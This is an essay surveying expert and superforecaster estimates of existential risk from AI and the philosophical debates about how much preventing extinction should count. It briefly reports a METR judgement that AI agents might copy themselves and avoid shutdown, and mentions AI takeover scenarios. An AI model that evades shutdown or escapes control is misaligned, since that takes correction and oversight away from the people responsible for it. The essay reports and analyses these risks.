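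The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt, in the spring of 2023, with only 22 people. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

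Doubt about the technology doesn't explain the disagreement either. Both groups thought there was roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, and the sceptics in about 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether terrible outcomes will come this century or much later.

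The groups also viewed history differently. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts thought of how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried experts were also readier to trust arguments with many steps. This fits a small difference that Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews, where pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

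The institute looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. In June 2026, METR judged that AI agents might plausibly manage a minimal rogue deployment, which comes close to such a finding. The sceptics had said demonstrations would move them more than theory, so they now have some reason to raise their estimates.

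### Newer panels

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart about AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

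The Forecasting Research Institute asked about risk separately from impact, because a higher impact doesn't have to mean a higher risk. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers May and June, reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people within five years.

| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
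|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress here means AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. Some of the optimists expected smaller disasters to force governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

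Even the rapid-progress figure for 2100 is slightly lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament for a catastrophe of the same size. This counts against the idea that every improvement in AI has raised expert estimates. It doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the two groups consist of different people.

On some questions, the panel's members predict what the rest of the panel will conclude instead of giving their own probability. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* complained that it had blurred the difference, and the institute corrected the wording.

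### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

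The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so this result doesn't show that the experts were better forecasters overall. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, for example. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change. Most importantly, people who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

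Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a much gloomier group. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This suggests that worried people can judge well how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't test whether they are right about what a very capable AI would do.

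The superforecasters should still be less confident in their estimates of the risk because they underestimated AI's progress. In the tournament, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI when they were asked, in Hadshar and her colleagues' survey, to assume that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The new estimate was still only about 1%, so most of their disagreement with the worried experts must come from something other than when transformative AI will arrive. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

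### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

It is tempting to put all these figures on one scale, but they refer to different outcomes over different periods.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
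| Worried experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Panel experts, 2026, assuming rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2100 | 10% |

One person could give several of these answers without contradiction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you see a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, a 4% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity with few deaths, and a 3% chance that it causes a disaster that kills a fifth of humanity before the survivors recover. Your answer would be 1% for extinction, 5% for the researchers' question and 4% for the panel's. Your figure for existential catastrophe could be from 1% to 5%, depending on how bad you think life under the AI would be.

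"Catastrophic" can also refer to much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing much changed. Examples of such an outcome were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Carlsmith equates a trillion dollars in damage with about six Hurricane Katrinas, so $100 billion is less than the damage from one Katrina.

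Dates cause similar trouble. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone in each of the next 7.4 decades, the chance that it does so by 2100 is

1 − 0.9⁷·⁴ ≈ 0.54

or 54%. But someone who expects the danger to peak soon and then pass could give 10% for the next decade and barely more for the whole century.

Forecasters also make different assumptions about what people will do. MIRI gives a figure of over 90%, assuming that governments don't step in. Others may give a low figure because they expect governments to step in, as a reader pointed out in response to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. It would be a mistake to cite such a figure as a reason not to regulate AI, since it is low only because the forecaster expected regulation.

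### Guesses with a percentage sign

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore all these estimates. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting similar cases or by calculating from a theory. Insurers use the first method when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. AI forecasters have no such group, because nothing that has happened before is much like a superintelligence escaping human control. Astronomers use the second method. They have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can use the laws of physics and data on thousands of small impacts to work out how often a large one should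 hit the Earth. No comparable theory exists for AI, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers".

The 2023 study strongly supports their first point. Its two groups did have reference classes in mind, slow historical change for one and the fate of large mammals for the other, but their final estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. Without an agreed way to choose between the two comparisons, neither can justify a precise number.

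People sometimes trust a forecaster's judgement because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no record can show whether somebody exaggerates very rare events. A common method of scoring forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the penalty is

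0.01² = 0.0001

Raising an ordinary forecast from 70% to 71% for something that does happen lowers the squared error by 0.3² − 0.29² = 0.0059, 59 times as much. Tiny differences in skill on other questions therefore hide a huge exaggeration of a rare risk. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably tell a perfect forecaster from one whose only fault was never going below 1%.

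Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons to suspect that the estimates are exaggerated. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Among people who work on AI safety, giving a high estimate can be a way to show commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that there are reasons for underestimates too, but they don't discuss them, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom. Bostrom had suggested one such reason in 2002. He argued that people find a future more believable if it would make a good story, and that a film in which everybody suddenly dies would be boring.

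If anyone must use these estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice looks weaker now that the experts have predicted AI progress more accurately, although their better forecasts of benchmark results don't show that they are right about extinction.

The Los Angeles Times quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND as saying that people usually present predictions of extinction as quantitative forecasts by qualified experts, but that they are "better understood as prophecies". This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents 10% as a measurement, but less fair to Hinton, who said in the same interview where he gave his figure that nobody knew how to estimate the probability.

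### Deciding without a good number

The usual reply is that governments have to decide what to do about AI anyway. A minister who leaves AI companies alone because he refuses to estimate the risk acts the same way as one who is certain the risk is zero. Drivers wear seat belts without calculating their chance of a crash, but they would not bother if they thought it was zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can act on AI risk without putting a number on it. They want policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the danger from AI is negligible. They object to burdensome restrictions that a government could justify only by someone's guess, because, they argue, a democratic state owes people reasons that they could reasonably accept.

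But they also wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader of their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast such things. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. His objection is a good answer to their confidence about restrictions, but it doesn't make anyone's percentage more reliable.

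A commenter on Marcus's newsletter who was studying AI risk for a PhD suggested that people first work out how high the risk would have to be to change what they do. As an invented example, suppose that stricter testing of AI models would be justified if the risk were above 0.1%, and a worldwide halt only if it were above 5%. The sceptics at 0.12% and the worried experts at 20% would then both support the testing and disagree only about the halt. Whether the risk was 10% or 20% would not affect either decision. Choosing real thresholds means deciding how much the future is worth.

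## How much preventing it should count against other goods

Money spent on preventing an existential catastrophe could instead buy malaria nets, and a law that slows AI down also postpones any cures AI might find. Whether prevention is worth these sacrifices depends partly on the size of the risk and partly on how bad it would be to lose everything that might have come after us, which forecasting can't determine.

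### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit posed the problem in its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. At today's population, the second outcome would mean about 8.2 billion deaths, and the third would add another 83 million. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was greater by a very wide margin, though he expected most people to think the difference between the first and second was much greater. His reason was that the 83 million survivors could rebuild over some centuries and their descendants might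 live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, whereas if everyone died there would be no descendants.

His conclusion depends on the survivors recovering. If they never recovered, humanity would already have lost most of its future in the second outcome, and the last 83 million deaths would add much less to the loss.

### From Parfit to Maxipok

Bostrom put numbers on Parfit's point. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, goes through the more cautious of Bostrom's two calculations. Suppose a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each of them lives to 100. The number of future lives is

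10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶

or ten thousand trillion. Now suppose somebody lowers the chance of losing all this by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

Bostrom's larger figure is 10⁵² lives. It assumes that our descendants spread through space and run human-like minds on computers, the kind of vision that Gebru and Torres object to. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right and imagines reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He writes that this reduction would still be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. A reader who posted *Help me understand this expected value calculation* couldn't reproduce the result. The multiplication gives 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives, so he understates his own answer by a factor of ten billion. An error that large makes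 no difference to his conclusion, which is a good reason to be uneasy about arguing this way.

Nick Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that making progress safe matters far more than making it fast. If the future lasts a billion years, raising the chance that we get it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million of those years. For a utilitarian who wants the largest total of well-being and doesn't mind risk, he wrote, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

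Nick Bostrom's later rule of thumb, Maxipok, is meant for a wider audience. Under it, anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule applies only to the pursuit of impartial good, so it doesn't require people to break promises or neglect their children.

### Reasons that don't need future people

Someone who distrusts all these numbers can still have good reasons to prevent extinction. The simplest is that it would kill everyone now alive. Thorstad cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. Suppose a safety programme lowered the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Counting only people alive today, it would save 830,000 lives on average. It would be as good a use of money as bed nets if it cost up to about $4.15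 billion, even if nobody cared at all about later generations. (The hard part is knowing whether any programme would lower the risk by that much.)

Other reasons to prevent extinction concern the past. Toby Ord borrows Edmund Burke's idea that society is a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. We inherited medicine, music and institutions from people we can't repay, so perhaps we owe it to them to pass these things on. Extinction would also leave humanity's projects unfinished, from physics to the pursuit of justice, and end every family and culture. These reasons are easy to accept, but none of them determines how much a government should spend on prevention. A person who feels a strong duty to past generations could still think that preventing children's deaths from malaria should come first.

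Concern for people now alive can also favour taking the risk. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will die without some great advance in medicine, and superintelligence might provide one. Suppose people would otherwise live for another 40 years on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If p is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy whenever

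(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. Bostrom's simplest model gives the same limit. He warns that this doesn't make a 97% risk acceptable, since the model ignores how the benefits are shared and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as the fiftieth. His fuller models still suggest that high risks are often worth accepting. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the course he favours under many assumptions: move quickly to the capability, then pause briefly before full deployment.

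In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, who had once put safety far ahead of speed, told critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he doesn't endorse the stance all things considered, but sees it as one voice in a "moral parliament". In the paper's introduction, he says he had meant to analyse the impersonal view too, but set it aside because the text was already so long.

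The surgery comparison is useful, but it makes a weak case for hurrying, since patients often wait for a better surgeon. Most people alive today would survive a ten-year wait, and if safety research in that time could reduce a 50% risk to 5%, they would have far better odds afterwards.

### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad has a different objection to Bostrom's large numbers. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he grants for the sake of argument that future people count and that we should maximise expected value, but argues that people who think existential risk is very high should usually put a *lower* value on reducing it.

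He begins with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence is worth the same amount, v. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4v, or four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

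Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting any later century. The chance of surviving this century goes up by fr. If we survive, we get this century, worth v, and then face the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

The gain does not depend on r. If r is 20% and f is 10%, this century's risk falls from 20% to 18%, and the gain is 0.1v. If r were 2%, the same f would cut this century's risk to 1.8% and also gain 0.1v. The cut would be less likely to save us, but the future it saved would be longer, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, because the risk would return in the next century.

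A tenth of a century is still an enormous benefit, about a billion lives if a century contains ten billion. But no charity or single law is likely to cut the total risk by a tenth. Thorstad gives the example of an action that cuts it by a trillionth, which would gain a trillionth of a century and might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

One objection is that later centuries could be much better than ours, with more people living happier lives. Thorstad models this too, and in the table value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, to its square, or to its cube. Cubic growth might suit a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a constant speed.

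| How value grows | 10% cut when r is 20% | 10% cut when r is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | About 75 million v |

Growth helps a great deal only if the risk is low, because at high risk humanity probably won't survive to enjoy it. Assuming that our actions protect every later century doesn't help much either. If r is 20%, cutting the risk in every century by 10% is worth about 0.56v.

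The same reasoning reduces Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives. As Thorstad points out, a billion lives per century and a risk of 20% per century give only four billion expected lives, fewer than are alive today. To have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk below about two in a million in every century. Starting from 20%, the tiny improvement in Bostrom's calculation would therefore require cutting the risk per century roughly a hundred-thousandfold.

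Population forecasts reduce the numbers further. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall. Thorstad cites a projection that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, no more than 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born after us, even if we avoid extinction. He doesn't count digital minds, which could multiply without human births, so this point is much weaker against Bostrom's larger figure.

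These corrections can change a real spending decision. Thorstad re-examines a study of a $250 billion programme to cut biological risks by 1%. On the study's highest estimate of the threat, the programme cost about 13 cents for each year of life saved. Thorstad's figure is $250, after allowing for a 20% risk per century from all causes and assuming the programme protects only this century. Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so on his figure the programme is a worse buy than bed nets, though still well within what many governments pay for health.

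### If the danger soon passes

Everything so far assumes that the danger never ends. Many people who worry about existential risk believe in a time of perils, in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of N perilous centuries and then drops to a lower level for good. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth:

| Perilous centuries (N) | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
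|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The top right figure is easy to check. A future with a risk of 0.01% per century is worth 9,999v, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% gives us an extra 2% chance of reaching it:

0.02 × 9,999v ≈ 200v

If only this century is perilous, the gain is 200v, two thousand times the 0.1v in the model where the danger never ends. If there are ten perilous centuries, we must also survive the other nine, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13%, so the gain falls to about 27v.

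Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on safety. If it lasts all year, survival is practically impossible, and the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a short time of perils inadequate. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so uniting everyone would multiply the number of people either government cares about by less than seven, whereas the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000 to get from 20% to 0.01%. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues instead that rich societies spend more on safety because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main dangers come from new technology rather than consumption,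 and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from Earth could also push one towards it.

Settling other planets would protect us from volcanoes and asteroids, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at only one in 10,000, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence in control of Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists".

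In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This possibility is the most important one for the debate about AI. Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and lock-in*, thinks existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He suggests that cheap detection and sterilisation could stop engineered diseases, and that aligned AI could block misaligned AI and enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching a safe state like this above 50%, and says that an argument like Thorstad's needs "99%+++" confidence that we will never reach one.

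A small chance does go a long way. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this is the only perilous century and that the risk then falls to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it stays at 20% for ever. The 10% cut is worth

0.01 × 200v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 2.1v

which is 21 times its value with no hope of safety. If safety meant a risk of only one in ten million per century, the answer would be about 2,000v.

Thorstad concedes that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting safety would be enough. But he thinks supporters need an argument for a chance even that high. Few things in nature rise for a while, then fall almost to nothing and stay there forever, so without such an argument he might put the chance below one in a billion. He adds that a risk that falls but flares up again every few centuries would be much less helpful to their case.

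Cutting the risk becomes very valuable only if the risk is high now and low later in the same future. Uncertainty about whether it is always high or always low is not enough. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 50% chance that it is 0.1% in every century. The future is then worth about 500v on average, but a 10% cut is worth only 0.1v in either case.

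AI gives a reason to expect high risk now and low risk later, because a superintelligence could be both the greatest danger and, if aligned, the best protection against later dangers. Thorstad's challenge is therefore weaker for AI than for pandemics or nuclear war. If only one century is perilous, pessimism about it even raises the value of prevention. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 200v if that risk is 20%, but only 20v if it is 2%.

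However, this defence requires people to build AI that they can trust to keep the peace almost indefinitely, and the same technology could make a tyranny permanent. The defence is also hard to reconcile with a ban on superintelligence. If humanity got through this century only by not building superintelligence, the danger would remain in the next, unless people had by then learned how to build it safely.

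### A safer world that is slightly worse

Some longtermists accept that the future could be astronomically valuable but reject Maxipok. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists have acquired weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. They ask whether the world's governments should form it.

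MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid one. The subscript 0 refers to a baseline in which we waste our time or money, and the subscript 1 refers to taking the action.

overall impact = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

They call the first part existential impact, the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second part is trajectory impact, the gain from making the surviving future better. If the future without a world government is worth 1, then

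(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The world government has a good existential impact and a larger, bad trajectory impact. Maxipok counts only the first and so recommends it, although it makes the future worse overall. (If the risk of extinction were above 5%, the government would be worth having.)

Maxipok would still be a safe guide if every possible future were either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible, and nothing we did could change that. A permanent loss of 5% could then never happen, and we could help only by making a good future more likely. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and consider three defences of it.

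Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would eventually find its way to the best path. Economics gives some reason to think so, because people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy as they get richer. Even slightly altruistic people with cosmic wealth might therefore give nearly all of it to moral causes. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to hear arguments that might change his mind. Generous people could also have the wrong ideals and spend their wealth on temples to their god.

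The second defence is that value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. This has some intuitive appeal. If a hundred billion happy, free people were living at peace on a restored Earth and wherever else they chose, few of us would give that up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But if other groups in the same universe were creating misery, the total value could still be anywhere from fairly good to terrible.

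The third is that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other, so a future that misses it is worth almost nothing by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, our senses respond less and less as a stimulus increases, and most people wouldn't swap ten very good years for three days of perfect bliss and a blank decade. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this one.

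Even if it is true, they argue, different groups may end up with different shares of space. If those who use resources in the best way control 30% of the stars, the future could be about 30% as good as possible, and raising their share to 31% would be a large gain even though it prevented no catastrophe. They think longtermists should work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as what rights digital beings have and who gets to own resources in space. They also suggest giving major treaties an expiry date, so that later generations have to decide whether to renew them.

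In the forum discussion of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt calls it a "type error" to argue that Maxipok is false (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). A rule of thumb isn't true or false, and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. The world-government case shows that Maxipok sometimes fails, which Bostrom never denied.

Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker version of Dichotomy plausible. He suggests that most of the things that could lock humanity out of the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had, and that a permanent loss of only 5% would be a rare exception. Most of these outcomes would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and preventing them would already be a priority under Maxipok.

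One of the other participants argued that Maxipok is easier to agree on, since America, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world but would never settle on which values to preserve. Another thought that splitting space among a vast number of groups would favour Dichotomy, because the groups' differences would average out and the total value would hardly depend on anything we do. The main thing would then be to survive until the split.

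MacAskill and Assadi have the stronger argument in principle, because nobody has given a good reason why there should be no futures of middling value. But they say much less about how to recognise actions that would do more good than preventing catastrophe, and Cotton-Barratt is right to press them on this. With AI, the same work often serves both aims, preventing catastrophe and making the future better in other ways. For example, keeping any one company or country from controlling the first superintelligence makes a permanent dictatorship less likely and gives people with better values a chance to shape more of the future.

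### Does it matter whether future people exist?

The large numbers on both sides of these arguments depend on the assumption that it is good to bring happy people into existence. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead puts this first among four ethical questions on which the priority of existential risk depends. He answers that it is good to create happy people, that each extra period of flourishing is worth no less than the one before, that future benefits should not be discounted, and that we should maximise expected value in gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. Given these answers, existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority.

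Many people would answer no to the first question. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but that creating happy people is morally neutral. On this view, extinction would not harm the 10¹⁶ people who would never be born. It would be dreadful because of the people it killed, and Parfit's second step would be much smaller than his first.

Neutrality about adding people has a well-known difficulty. Suppose a couple could have a daughter whose life would be worth 50 on some scale, or the same daughter with a life worth 80. If having her is exactly as good as not having her in both cases, the two lives must be equally good. But the life worth 80 is clearly better for her. A defender can reply that having a child and not having one can't be ranked, which avoids the contradiction but makes it harder to say what someone who accepts neutrality should do.

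The opposite view, that the population with the largest total well-being is best, also has a problem. Ten billion people with lives worth 100 each have a total well-being of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with lives worth 1 each, barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so on this view they are the better population. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and spent much of his career trying to avoid it.

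The choice of view has large consequences for how fast to build AI. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, so each year of delay costs 60 million lives. Counting only the deaths of people now alive, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

60,000,000 ÷ 8,300,000,000 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points. Someone who counts a billion years of future generations equally would accept the delay for a reduction of one in a billion. The first person might reasonably oppose a long pause that the second would regard as an obvious bargain, even if they agreed about every fact.

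Discounting is a less promising way to reduce the weight given to the future. Economists often count later benefits for less, partly because we may not survive to enjoy them, but Thorstad's models already include that risk. Some economists also discount benefits simply for being later. At 1% a year, a life 500 years from now would count for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1/150, of a life today. By the same rule, a person in 1526 should have cared more about one neighbour than about 150 of us, which most philosophers find hard to defend.

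### Futures worse than nothing

People who think that suffering matters more than happiness set a higher standard for a future worth having. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future with 100 units of happiness and a 1% chance of one with 100 units of suffering. Someone who gives suffering the same weight as happiness values this prospect at 98. Someone who gives it a hundred times the weight gets

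0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 × 100 = −1

and would think it slightly better for there to be no future at all.

The idea that value has an upper limit can also lead to the same conclusion. MacAskill and Assadi describe an "Infernotopia", in which the solar system's resources are used to keep a huge number of beings in agony for very long lives. Making Infernotopia ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, even though making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better. If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, the worst future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good, since roughly that many star systems are within reach. Even a minuscule chance of the worst future would then outweigh everything else, and extinction might be an improvement. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to doubt that a limit on value can support Maxipok.

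One participant in the forum discussion thought such futures very unlikely, because people whose lives were unbearable could end them. He made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. His argument is not very reassuring about digital minds, which might be unable to switch themselves off, or about farm animals, which can't end their own lives.

A person with these views still has reason to worry about AI. AI systems that took over, or a dictator with obedient ones, might create or tolerate suffering on a scale no human society could produce. But such a person would give priority to preventing the worst outcomes, and would judge any safety measure by the kind of future it makes likely as well as by whether anyone survives.

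### Tiny chances of vast value

Bostrom's calculations also trouble people, including many who accept the rest of his argument, because they lead to what philosophers call fanaticism. If you always maximise expected value, a large enough benefit can outweigh any certain one, however small the chance of getting it. By Bostrom's larger figure, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be better than saving the lives of everyone on Earth for certain.

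Rejecting it is harder than it looks. Imagine that you are sure to save ten lives, and somebody offers you a 99% chance of saving a thousand instead. That seems a good trade. Next comes an offer to multiply the prize by a hundred again, in return for another 1% of your remaining chance. Each trade looks as good as the last, but after 1,000 of them your chance of saving anyone is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

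and with enough further trades it becomes as small as you like. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every way out is uncomfortable. You can keep trading, or refuse at some point to give up a sliver of probability for an enormously larger prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

One way to avoid giving up a sure good for ever smaller chances of ever larger ones is to put an upper limit on value, so that the prizes eventually stop growing. But the limit applies to everything of value in the universe, so how much good you can do now might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on whether there are flourishing aliens in another galaxy. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd. Others would be averse to risk, or would ignore probabilities below some threshold, but then they have to decide where to set it.

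How much this matters depends on who is deciding. Suppose a donor can spend $1,000 to lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. If only people alive today count, the donation saves 0.0083 lives on average, or one for every $120,000, a far worse return than bed nets offer. If Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives count, it saves 10,000. The donor's choice depends entirely on whether to trust a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, and on whether the risk will stay low enough afterwards for those people to live.

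A government that could lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is in a much easier position, because it would save an average of 8.3 million people alive today, without counting anyone not yet born.
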